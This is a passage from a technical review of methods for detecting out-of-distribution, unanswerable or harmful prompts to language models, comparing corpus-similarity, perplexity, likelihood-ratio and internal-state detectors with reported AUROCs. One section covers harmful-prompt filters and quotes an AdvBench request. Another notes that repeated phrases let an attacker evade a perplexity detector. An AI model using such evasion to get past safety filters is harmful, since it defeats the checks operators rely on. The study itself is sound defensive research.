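Suppose there are 99 sample questions and 96 of them match the collection at least as well as the new one. The p-value is 1 − 97/100, or 0.03, so a test at the 5% level would flag the new question. Unlike an arbitrary cut-off, the test has a false-alarm rate that is known in advance. It will flag about 5% of answerable questions, provided that they come from the same distribution as the sample.

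Li and colleagues tried this with 18 medical textbooks and with a collection of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Questions from US medical licensing exams served as answerable for the textbooks, and questions written from research abstracts served as answerable for PubMed. Using the closest passage as the score, they obtained these AUROCs:

| Questions treated as unanswerable | Textbooks | PubMed |
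|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | 0.9999 | 0.9994 |
| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.946 | 0.829 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.854 | 0.744 |
| Biomedical yes/no questions (BioASQ) | 0.968 | 0.657 |

The test almost perfectly separates medical questions from common-sense questions, which a much simpler topic filter might also do. It does much worse at the harder task of separating one kind of medical question from another.

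The labels make the lower figures hard to interpret. Questions are labeled unanswerable based on the dataset they came from, without checking whether the documents answer them. PubMed abstracts probably answer some of the BioASQ questions, so a detector that correctly classified those as answerable would be marked wrong. As with T3, the experiment partly measures whether questions from different datasets look different.

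Operators often have documents but no sample of answerable questions. Li and colleagues therefore gave passages to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had it write questions that each passage answers. Thresholds based on these synthetic questions caught over 99% of general-knowledge questions with six of the seven scores tested, about the same as thresholds based on real questions. The exception was entropy, which measures how evenly the similarity is spread over the retrieved passages. The 5% guarantee doesn't hold with synthetic questions, because real users may ask differently. The synthetic textbook questions did differ somewhat from the real exam questions, which the researchers attribute to the exams' complexity.

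They also found that an embedding model that is good at finding documents can still be poor at detecting unanswerable questions. Of six retrieval models, MedCPT, which was trained on biomedical searches, led to the most accurate answers on the licensing exam but had the lowest AUROC for detection. The researchers suggest that specialised training made it worse at setting general questions apart.

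The two tasks also use similarity scores differently. A search only has to rank the passages correctly for one question at a time, so it works even if the best passage scores 0.91 and the next 0.90. A detector compares scores between questions, so it fails if the best passage for an irrelevant question scores higher, at 0.92. An operator who picks an embedding model for its search results therefore still has to test it as a detector.

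Testing questions in groups makes the task easier. Li and colleagues compared the scores of 50 new questions with those of 50 answerable ones. The test always detected a difference when 30% of the new questions were about common sense, but medical questions from MMLU had to make up at least 60% before it detected them every time. An operator can use a test like this to find out whether users' interests have moved away from the documents, but not to decide which questions to reject.

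### Unusual prompts and harmful prompts

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks on a model must depart from natural language and are therefore out-of-distribution by definition. That may be true of attacks that use strings of junk characters, but many harmful requests are plain sentences. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, includes "Outline a plan to steal from a charity or nonprofit organization". Replacing "steal from" with "raise money for" makes the request harmless while keeping nearly the same words and structure.

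The assumption can fail badly with ordinary nearest-neighbour distance. In a comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, this method had an AUROC of 0.22 on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful prompts, meaning that harmful prompts were usually closer to the safe reference set than safe prompts were. T3 did better, at 0.61 to 0.73 depending on the version, but worse than DuoGuard, at 0.85.

Harmless prompts, such as a poem in an invented language or a page of chess notation, may also be far from every reference prompt. One of T3's own tests blurs the distinction between unusual and harmful prompts. On WildGuardMix, a set of prompts for testing safety filters, the researchers counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled either "harmful" or "adversarial", so a harmless prompt with adversarial wording would count as harmful.

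The difference can be put in terms of probability. Let p_safe(x) and p_harm(x) be the densities of a prompt x among safe and harmful prompts, and let π be the share of all prompts that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is harmful is

P(harmful | x) = π × p_harm(x) / [π × p_harm(x) + (1 − π) × p_safe(x)]

T3 estimates only how typical x is of safe prompts. Two invented prompts show what this leaves out when 1% of all prompts are harmful:

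| Prompt | p_safe | p_harm | Chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Ordinary wording | 100 | 10,000 | 50% |

The strange prompt is a hundred times rarer among safe prompts than the ordinary one, so T3's approach would flag it first. But the ordinary prompt has a 50% chance of being harmful, while the strange one is no more likely to be harmful than the average prompt.

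*PROOD* (Tint, 2025) estimates both densities and uses the model's response as well as the prompt. For a label such as "harmful or illegal", the method has a language model write 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, then adds a response to each. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the combined prompt and response vectors of each group, and classifies a new pair by the ratio of the two densities. The method loses T3's main advantage, because someone has to name the kinds of harm in advance.

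The model's response can clarify an ambiguous prompt. In Tint's example, "How can I kill a child" may be about violence or about stopping a child process, a program started by another program. An answer about operating systems indicates the harmless meaning. On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 score of 0.934, compared with 0.871 for the best competing method (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Some of that gain may come from recognising refusals, since a refusal means the model has already classified the request as unsafe. The safe prompts also came from a different dataset, so the doubt about sources applies here too.

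Unusualness is a better signal when the operator wants to keep a system on one subject. The operator of a mathematics tutor, for example, may want to turn away requests for recipes even though they are harmless. Ganguly and colleagues report that nearly all the methods they tried could pick out prompts about philosophy, literature or cooking when the reference set consisted of mathematics problems.

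## Detectors that use the model's own probabilities

A corpus search requires the training data or a substitute for it, but a perplexity detector needs only the model. It computes a text's perplexity and flags the text as unfamiliar if the result exceeds a threshold. Pretraining adjusts a model to give high probabilities to its training corpus, so high perplexity, which means low probability, should be a sign that the text is unlike the corpus.

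Some researchers compute the perplexity of the prompt and others that of the model's answer. The two can disagree, because an odd prompt may have an obvious answer, such as "yes", and an ordinary request for a poem allows thousands of good answers, each improbable.

### What else changes perplexity

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that a text's total probability was highly sensitive to its length, so they used perplexity instead. But perplexity is an average over tokens, so one rare name can still raise it sharply in a short prompt. Suppose every token in an eight-token question has a probability of 1/4, which gives a perplexity of 4. Replacing one token with a village name that has a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 19. In a 100-token prompt, the same replacement raises it only to 4.5. The training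 data may cover the village well, since its name is improbable mainly because thousands of other names could have appeared in its place.

Some kinds of text are also harder to predict than others, however common they are. If each digit is a token, a string of random digits has a perplexity of about 10, even if the corpus contains millions of such strings, because a perfect model can give each digit a probability of only 1/10. A sequence that counts up from one has a perplexity close to 1 after the first few numbers.

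Repetition can make a perplexity-based detector worse than guessing. Arora and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether the first sentence implies the second, and tested whether the model's perplexity could identify altered pairs. When the alteration added the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence, the AUROC was 0.196, which means the altered pairs usually had lower perplexity than the originals. The AUROC was 0.045 for pairs in which the second sentence repeated the first with one word changed to its opposite. The researchers warn that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector.

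### Why the likeliest text can be atypical

Repetition is an example of a more general problem, which is that the most probable sequence can be unlike the sequences a source usually produces. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely as any one sequence with 90 heads and ten tails. Yet the coin produces 100 heads only about once in 38,000 attempts, while about 94% of attempts give between 85 and 95 heads. Exactly 90 heads is more likely than 100 because about 17 trillion different sequences contain exactly 90 heads, and only one contains 100.

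A perplexity threshold would rate 100 heads as the most familiar result possible. Someone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same pattern in image models. They trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to any image, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then gave it photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. They report the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density:

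| Images | Model trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to its own training images. The same effect appeared in two other kinds of model and was present throughout training. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

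*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that such failures are most common when the new data is simpler than the training data. A standard identity shows why this matters. If texts come from a source q, and a model p scores them, then

average negative log-probability = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the entropy of the source, measures how unpredictable it is, and KL(q‖p) measures how far it differs from the model. A detector should respond to KL, but perplexity depends on the sum of the two. If the model assigns the biased coin its true odds, that coin has an H of 0.325 and a KL of 0. A coin that always lands heads has an H of 0 and a KL of 0.105, so it gets a better average score even though it is the one that differs from the model.

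In a follow-up, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Their test uses the typical set, the outcomes whose negative log-probability is close to the average. For a batch of M inputs, the test statistic is

ε̂ = |average of −log p(x) over the batch − H(p)|

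where H(p) is the model's entropy. The batch is OOD if ε̂ is too large. In practice, the researchers replaced H(p) with the model's average score on its training data. They set the threshold by drawing many random batches from held-out data and seeing how much ε̂ varied.

For 100 tosses of the biased coin, the test gives:

| Heads | Negative log-probability per toss | Distance from 0.325 |
|---|---|---|
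| 100 | 0.105 | 0.220 |
| 90 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.545 | 0.220 |

A perplexity threshold could reject only the bottom row, while the typicality test treats the top and bottom rows alike.

The test detected the unfamiliar images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of model.

The test also can't tell another source from the model if every typical outcome of that source is typical for the model too, as the researchers acknowledge. A machine that produces a tail on every tenth toss and heads otherwise would pass, because it gives exactly the expected 90 heads in 100 tosses. Similarly, a prompt that mixes boilerplate with gibberish could have a typical perplexity.

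Others doubt that typicality explains the failures at all. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Choi and colleagues had considered this explanation and decided it was not crucial. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that errors in the models are a more plausible cause. CIFAR-10 contains no photographs like those in SVHN, so an accurate density would be close to zero for house numbers. The coin example is different because the right coin can land heads 100 times in a row. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) also attributes the failures partly to the models. It recommends comparing them with simple bell-shaped distributions and avoiding several convolutional designs for detection until the problem is resolved.

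The coin seems the better analogy for text in at least one case. After five repetitions of a phrase, a sixth is quite likely in real web text, so a model that predicts it is not making an error. But few people write prompts that repeat a phrase this way.

### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio is meant to cancel whatever makes a text easy or hard to predict in general. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed one for identifying bacteria from their DNA, where a system should notice when a sequence comes from a kind of bacterium it has never seen. They trained a model on DNA from known bacteria, but its probabilities hardly separated known from unknown kinds (AUROC 0.626). The probabilities depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor guide to whether the model has seen that kind of bacterium.

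Ren and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same data with random mutations, usually in 10% to 20% of positions. The mutations destroy the patterns specific to each kind of bacterium but preserve general features such as the share of G and C. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

where p is the original model and p_background is the model trained on mutated data. A low value means that the sequence is probably OOD. If both models handle the general features equally well, those features cancel. The researchers suggest that a text could be divided similarly, into very common words and words that carry the meaning. Their ratio did significantly better than plain likelihood on images, and they report that it was the best method on their DNA test.

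The ratio needs a suitable mutation rate. Too few mutations leave the specific patterns intact, while too many would destroy the general features as well. Ren and colleagues chose the rate using a separate set of OOD examples, or simulated ones when they had none, so the method still depends on some assumptions about what will be unfamiliar.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* applies the idea to language models without training a special background model. It compares a finetuned model with the pretrained model from which developers made it:

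S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_finetuned(x)

Here a high value means OOD. Two invented texts show how this can reverse a judgement based on one model. Suppose that a hospital has finetuned a model on medical records:

| Text | Log-probability, pretrained | Log-probability, finetuned | log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long note about a rare drug | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| Short greeting | −10 | −14 | +4 |

The finetuned model gives the greeting a higher probability than the medical note, so a detector that used only this model would flag the note. A detector that used the ratio would flag the greeting instead, because finetuning made the note easier to predict and the greeting harder.

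The theoretical case for such a ratio is strong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible test divides a text's probability under the OOD distribution by its probability under the familiar one. Nobody knows the OOD distribution, so the pretrained model takes its place. Using a single model's likelihood amounts to assuming that all unfamiliar texts are equally probable, including random strings of characters.

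The researchers finetuned Llama 2 7B on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and tested it on other texts. The table shows the AUROCs:

| Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means the detector ranked nearly every pair backwards. The researchers attribute this to length, since the newsgroup posts are much longer than the texts in SST-2 and RTE. Perplexity would have removed much of this effect, but it is not one of the baselines, so the table overstates how much of the improvement requires a second model.

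Harder tests give a better idea of the gain. In these, all the texts were requests to the same kind of assistant, and the unfamiliar ones were of types missing from the finetuning data. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993 on SNIPS and from 0.821 to 0.917 on CLINC150. A method that also used CLINC150's 150 category labels reached 0.982 on that dataset.

The ratio can also do worse than likelihood. When the researchers finetuned the model on ordinary text messages and tested it on spam, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio 0.866. The ratio depends on the pretrained model predicting unfamiliar texts well, which it should do if they are normal language. But spammers often misspell words on purpose, so their messages are improbable under both models. Finetuning the second model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but this requires examples of what the detector is supposed to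 find.

Short questions caused a different problem. The researchers tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 finetuned for mathematics, on general questions from SQuAD and BoolQ. When they computed the ratio from the question alone, the AUROC was 0.21 for SQuAD and 0.13 for BoolQ. They then let the model answer first. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath calculated 60% of 50 states and answered "30". Computing the ratio from the answer's probabilities given the question raised the AUROCs to 0.74 and 0.75.

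This version failed on a model finetuned for law, with AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.13 on the same two sets. Scoring the answer without the question worked on that model, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89, and was still better than chance on the mathematics model, with 0.64 and 0.61. An operator would need examples of unfamiliar questions to find out which version works better on a particular model.

Even a perfect ratio detects only departures from the finetuning data. To detect departures from the pretraining corpus, developers would need a broader model than the pretrained one, and there is no obvious candidate. If they instead compared the pretrained model with a smaller one or with one trained on scrambled text, a high ratio would partly reflect how much the pretrained model had learned about language in general, including how to predict sentences that were never in its corpus.

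### Changes of setting and changes of meaning

Arora and colleagues explain why one detector may succeed where another fails. They divide the features of a text into semantic features, which help determine the correct label, and background features, which don't. For a classifier trained to judge the tone of film reviews, "best" is a semantic feature, while "film", as opposed to "book", is a background feature. This classifier faces a background shift if it receives book reviews. An assistant that books flights faces a semantic shift if someone asks it for a meal voucher.

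They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. One used the perplexity of a finetuned GPT-2. The other used the confidence of a classifier, measured by the probability it gave to its preferred label. Both models had a little over 100 million parameters. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Familiar → unfamiliar | Type of shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
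| Five common news topics → other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories → other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film sentences (SST-2) → business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Image captions (SNLI) → news and Wikipedia text (RTE) | Background | 0.946 | 0.787 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The researchers had predicted this. A classifier learns to ignore features that don't affect the label, while a language model has to predict every word, including those that make no difference to the task.

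Detecting a shift may not help, because a classifier can stay accurate on unfamiliar text. The classifier trained on film sentences was right 94.4% of the time on business reviews and 93.8% of the time on film sentences. Perplexity separated the two sets almost perfectly, but an operator who rejected the unfamiliar reviews would have gained nothing. In the SNLI–RTE test, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, so the same kind of warning would have been useful, but perplexity alone could not distinguish between these cases.

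Neither detector did well on small changes that reverse the correct answer. When people edited film reviews as little as possible to turn praise into criticism or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.535 for perplexity and 0.637 for the classifier's confidence. Larger models made confidence a better detector of one background shift but made little difference on a semantic shift.

These results don't transfer directly to a general-purpose language model. Its prompts have no fixed set of labels, so nobody can say in advance which words are background. In a request to translate a poem, for example, the style is part of the task. But the comparison is a reason to expect perplexity to rise more reliably for an unfamiliar style or setting than for an unfamiliar question in familiar words, such as the earlier rot-2 example.

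### Probabilities against internal vectors

A model's internal activity may reveal an unfamiliar input even when its probabilities don't. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared the two on a summarisation model trained on BBC articles and on a translation model. They averaged the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of a text, either the input or the model's output, to get one vector z. They then measured its distance from the training texts, using

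MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average of the training vectors and Σ describes how widely they spread in each direction. A given distance counts for more in a direction where the training vectors vary little.

The better score subtracts the same measure for a broad background collection, in this case ordinary web text. This relative distance works like a likelihood ratio, but with vectors instead of probabilities, and shows whether a text is closer to BBC articles than to the web in general. For summarisation, each set needed only 10,000 examples, so the method is more like using a small reference set than searching a pretraining corpus.

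Perplexity did much worse on summarisation:

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity of the summary | Relative distance of the article | Relative distance of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The model was more confident in its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than in those of BBC articles, even though it often produced a useless copyright notice for CNN articles. Fixed phrases like this are easy to predict, so the model can be confident in a useless summary, which makes this kind of failure dangerous.

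The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate the vectors of BBC articles from those of web text. It scored 0.997 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but it gave similar scores to news from other publishers and to casual dialogues. The relative distance placed other news between BBC articles and dialogues, which is more useful if the model can still summarise text close to its training data.

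Ren and colleagues found perplexity a reasonable way to choose the better outputs when the inputs were familiar. Once the inputs shifted, combining perplexity with their distance score worked much better. It can therefore be worth running a detector of unfamiliar inputs alongside a predictor of poor answers.

For English-to-French translation, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets that the experiment counted as out-of-distribution (OOD). The relative distance of the input reached at least 0.80 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts, where no method did better than about 0.51. The legal texts may not have been very unfamiliar, since they shared more single words with the training data than any other test set did.

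Hofmann and colleagues later repeated the translation test with a newly trained model, and perplexity did much better. Its AUROC was 0.913 on both IT texts and film subtitles, compared with 0.343 and 0.359 in the earlier work. The new model used the same general design and training collection, but a different training method and far fewer training steps. Nobody has shown which difference matters. Perplexity may therefore not work equally well on two models, even if they perform the same task.

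### Newer detectors on internal states

Averaging a text's token vectors can hide the unusual ones. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two tokens per text. The tokens lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in familiar texts, and at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in unfamiliar ones. Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise. It compares each token's vector with a set of learned vectors and gives more weight to tokens that match them. It then measures how far the weighted average is from the corresponding average over all training texts. It repeats this with many learned vectors and adds up the squared differences. The language model stays unchanged, and the detector doesn't need unfamiliar examples, though it improves if it has some.

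On summarisation, AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 0.989 when applied to the input, compared with 0.638 for the perplexity of the output. It did much worse on translation, where its best average AUROC was 0.774, compared with 0.723 for perplexity. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences also accepted about 70% of unfamiliar ones.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity is more competitive on translation than on summarization because a sentence usually has few good translations, while an article has many good summaries. High perplexity on a translation therefore often means that the model is translating poorly, but on a summary it may only mean that many wordings would work. The same would be true of poems and of answers to open-ended questions put to a chatbot.

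Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use internal states to predict wrong answers. Just before a model chooses a token, it has an internal vector z, and each possible token c has a weight vector w_c. The model's preferred token is the one with the highest score w_c · z (some models also add a constant for each token). For a preferred token a and an alternative c, the distance that z would have to move before the model preferred c is at least

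|(w_a − w_c) · z| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

A small distance means a slight change in the internal state could alter the choice. The method scales this distance by the size of z, averages it over the most likely alternatives, and then averages the result over the answer. A second score measures how closely z aligns with the preferred token's weight vector.

They tested the scores on questions about common sense (CSQA) and mathematics (GSM8K and AQuA). The table compares perplexity with the distance score, when the number of alternatives was chosen separately for each dataset:

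| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Distance | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Distance | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The improvement was consistent, and the detector added little time, at 32.7 milliseconds per token compared with 31.9 without it. But with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78, it still rates many wrong answers as safer than right ones. The researchers add that the advantage can shrink on questions whose answers are only a few tokens long.

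These AUROCs also differ from those for BBC articles because the positive cases are wrong answers, not unfamiliar prompts. The scores came from OOD detection, but they contain little information about any training distribution. Both originally required the average internal vector over the training data. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical to compute for a large language model, so they calculate a substitute from the model's weights. For Llama 3.2 3B, the substitute is zero. With the second score, the substitute gave an AUROC of 0.661 on CSQA, while an average over CSQA training questions gave 0.628.

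The distance score is therefore best understood as a measure of the model's certainty. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer about a familiar subject, and it can split probability between "big" and "large" when either would be correct.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a particular text was in its training corpus. It assumes that a text is easier for a model to predict if the model was trained on it. It has the same confounds as familiarity, because a text may be easy to predict without being in the corpus.

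Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced a score called Min-K%. It averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens in a text. They reasoned that an unseen text is likely to contain a few tokens that surprise the model, while a text from the corpus is less likely to. Two invented texts of ten tokens show how this differs from perplexity:

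| Token probabilities | Perplexity | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 1/4 | 4 | −1.39 |
| Eight at 1/2, two at 1/64 | 4 | −4.16 |

Both texts have the same perplexity, but Min-20% uses only the two least probable tokens in each, so it scores the second text as less likely to be in the corpus. A single rare name could have the same effect on a text's score.

To test the score, the researchers built WikiMIA from Wikipedia articles about events. Articles from before 2017 served as members, since most models had probably trained on Wikipedia. Articles about events in 2023 served as non-members, because the models predate those events. Min-K% had an average AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method.

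The two groups differ in subject as well as membership. An article about 2023 mentions different people and dates than an article about 2014, so a score could separate the groups by detecting new subjects. Three papers in 2024 showed that this problem was serious.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several methods on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. The Pile has a held-out part from the same sources. When members (texts in the training data) and non-members came from the same distribution, most methods barely beat guessing. The researchers point out that a large model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times among billions of others, which leaves little trace. They also found that methods could appear to succeed when the non-members came from a later period than the members.

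In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the texts. It could separate the supposed members from the non-members in widely used test sets without using the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr reached the same conclusion in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* with similarly simple methods, some of which just looked for dates. These blind methods often did better than the published attacks.

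The blind methods also weaken the case that the attacks are good detectors of unfamiliar text. If the dates alone separate the two groups, a high AUROC on those groups doesn't show that the model's probabilities add anything to what the dates reveal, or that the score would detect unfamiliar text without such clues.

A fair test chooses members and non-members at random from the same pool before training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many models of up to a billion parameters, some with a given text and some without it, and compared the probabilities these models assigned to the text. The attack beat guessing, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. It also requires training many reference models on similar data, which is far more work than searching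 the corpus when it is available.

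## Corpus scores and likelihood scores compared

Likelihood scores take much less computation than corpus scores, because the model already computes the probabilities when it reads a prompt or writes an answer. Indexing a whole corpus is only worthwhile if corpus scores predict something more accurately than likelihood scores do, or predict something that likelihood scores don't.

Researchers have tested how well the two kinds of score predict four things: whether an answer is wrong, how accurate a model is on a benchmark, whether a text was in the training data, and whether an input comes from an unfamiliar source. Only the last is out-of-distribution detection in the usual sense, and researchers have compared the scores directly on it least often. A score that predicts one of the four well can predict another poorly.

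### Counting documents that contain the answer

Much of the interest in corpus scores goes back to *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the main person or thing in the question and the correct answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, to count "Dante" and "Alighieri" as the same person.

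BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten matching documents and more than 55% of questions with about 10,000. Questions about rare facts might be harder, so the researchers also looked at how well people did when they could read the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The researchers then deleted about 30% of the corpus, consisting of the documents that matched a sample of questions, and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents.

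This is strong evidence that the amount of relevant text affects what a model learns, but the count can't serve as a detector because it requires the correct answer, which a detector doesn't have. When the question's subject and its answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, counting either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. For example, a question about an obscure episode in Dante's life contains a very common name, so the count for the name is high even though almost nothing in the corpus covers the episode.

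The researchers also discarded questions with no matching documents, reasoning that most were probably linking errors, but these are the questions a detector would most need to flag.

### Word counts against the probability of an answer

Zhang and colleagues measured how well counts predict wrong answers when the correct answer is unknown. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and searched 1.3 trillion tokens of the models' training corpus. They tested the models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which ask factual questions without supporting text, and on CoQA, which supplies a passage and usually takes a short phrase from it as the answer. In the main analysis, they treated an answer as wrong unless it exactly matched a reference answer.

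For the larger model, counts from the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, but had no measurable relation with correctness on CoQA. The CoQA result makes sense, because the model can read the answer in the passage however rare the question's wording is. The average log-probability of the model's answer was the best single predictor on all three datasets.

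The count of the answer itself had a less simple relation to correctness. On the factual questions, very common answers were often wrong, which the researchers attribute to memorised or templated text. Among rarer answers, a higher count tended to go with being right, so a single threshold can't fit both patterns. On CoQA, the answer's frequency strongly predicted correctness, but the relation was noticeably weaker when the researchers accepted answers that only partly matched the reference. Part of the relation may therefore arise because short, common phrases are more likely to match a reference word for word.

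The researchers then trained classifiers to combine the scores. They tested these on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be right half the time. A shallow decision tree, which sorts answers with up to three yes-or-no tests, was one of the classifiers. The table gives accuracy and its standard deviation over five runs:

| Dataset | Classifier | Answer's log-probability only | With raw counts added |
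|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Threshold | 0.762 ± 0.018 | – |
| TriviaQA | Neural network | 0.776 ± 0.023 | 0.781 ± 0.018 |
| NQ-Open | Threshold | 0.642 ± 0.126 | – |
| NQ-Open | Shallow tree | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |
| CoQA | Shallow tree | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

On TriviaQA, the best classifier with counts beat the best one without them by about half a percentage point. On NQ-Open, using counts gave a gain of 14 points over the tree without them, but only 8.5 points over a plain threshold on the log-probability. The threshold's results varied by more than 8.5 points between runs.

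The NQ-Open test sets also seem to have had only 33 questions each, because nearly all the reported averages are multiples of 1/165, as five runs of 33 questions would produce. If the sets were that size, the tree with counts classified an average of 24 of the 33 answers correctly, the threshold about 21, and the tree without counts about 19.

The gain also can't be attributed entirely to the counts. The larger set of features included the log-probability of the question, and some of the benefit came from detecting a formatting fault. The prompts marked questions with "Q:" and answers with "A:", and the model sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, for instance when asked when builders finished the Tower of London. In one tree, a score from token-pair counts isolated 57 wrong answers, and the examples the researchers give from that group all consist of "Q:". Raw counts could also detect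 this fault, since identical answers have identical counts, but a program that checks whether the answer is "Q:" could do so without a trillion-token index.

Ordinary questions often contain sequences that are absent from the corpus. In NQ-Open, 4.8% of the 3-grams, 21.1% of the 4-grams and 44.4% of the 5-grams never occur in it. Many of the missing sequences are unremarkable, such as "asked king to send him". A rule that flagged every question with an unseen 5-gram would probably flag most of NQ-Open. Short sequences wouldn't help a detector much either, because they are nearly always present.

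### Counts as a reason to search

Min and colleagues' system, QuCo-RAG, is stronger evidence for corpus scores. It fetches passages before the model answers if the names in the question are rare in the corpus, and during the answer if a sentence links two names that never occur near each other in the corpus.

One of the researchers' examples is a question about the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's title is rare, so the system fetched passages, and the model then correctly named the director, Xawery Żuławski, but made up a name for his mother, Anna Żuławski. That name and the director's never occur together in the corpus, so the system searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother" and found her correct name, Małgorzata Braunek.

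The system beat all its rivals with OLMo-2 models of three sizes. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the percentages of answers that were exactly right were:

| OLMo-2 model | No retrieval | Best rival | Count-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 13 billion | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 32 billion | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |

Several of the rivals use the model's probabilities or internal states to decide when to search, but QuCo-RAG's lead over them may not come only from using the corpus instead. The accuracy of the final answer also depends on the query, the passages retrieved and how well the model uses them. In the film example, a low probability did trigger a search in a rival system called FLARE, but FLARE put the wrong director's name into its query and retrieved irrelevant documents. QuCo-RAG leaves the doubtful name out. A better query could therefore explain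 part of its lead even if both systems were equally good at detecting errors.

QuCo-RAG also searched more often, making 2.61 searches per question with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 1.03 to 1.39 for the four rivals that use internal signals. More searching alone doesn't ensure accuracy, since a system that searched after every sentence made 4.96 searches per question and got only 21.1% right. Still, a fair test of detection would give every system the same queries and number of searches, and change only the signal that triggers them.

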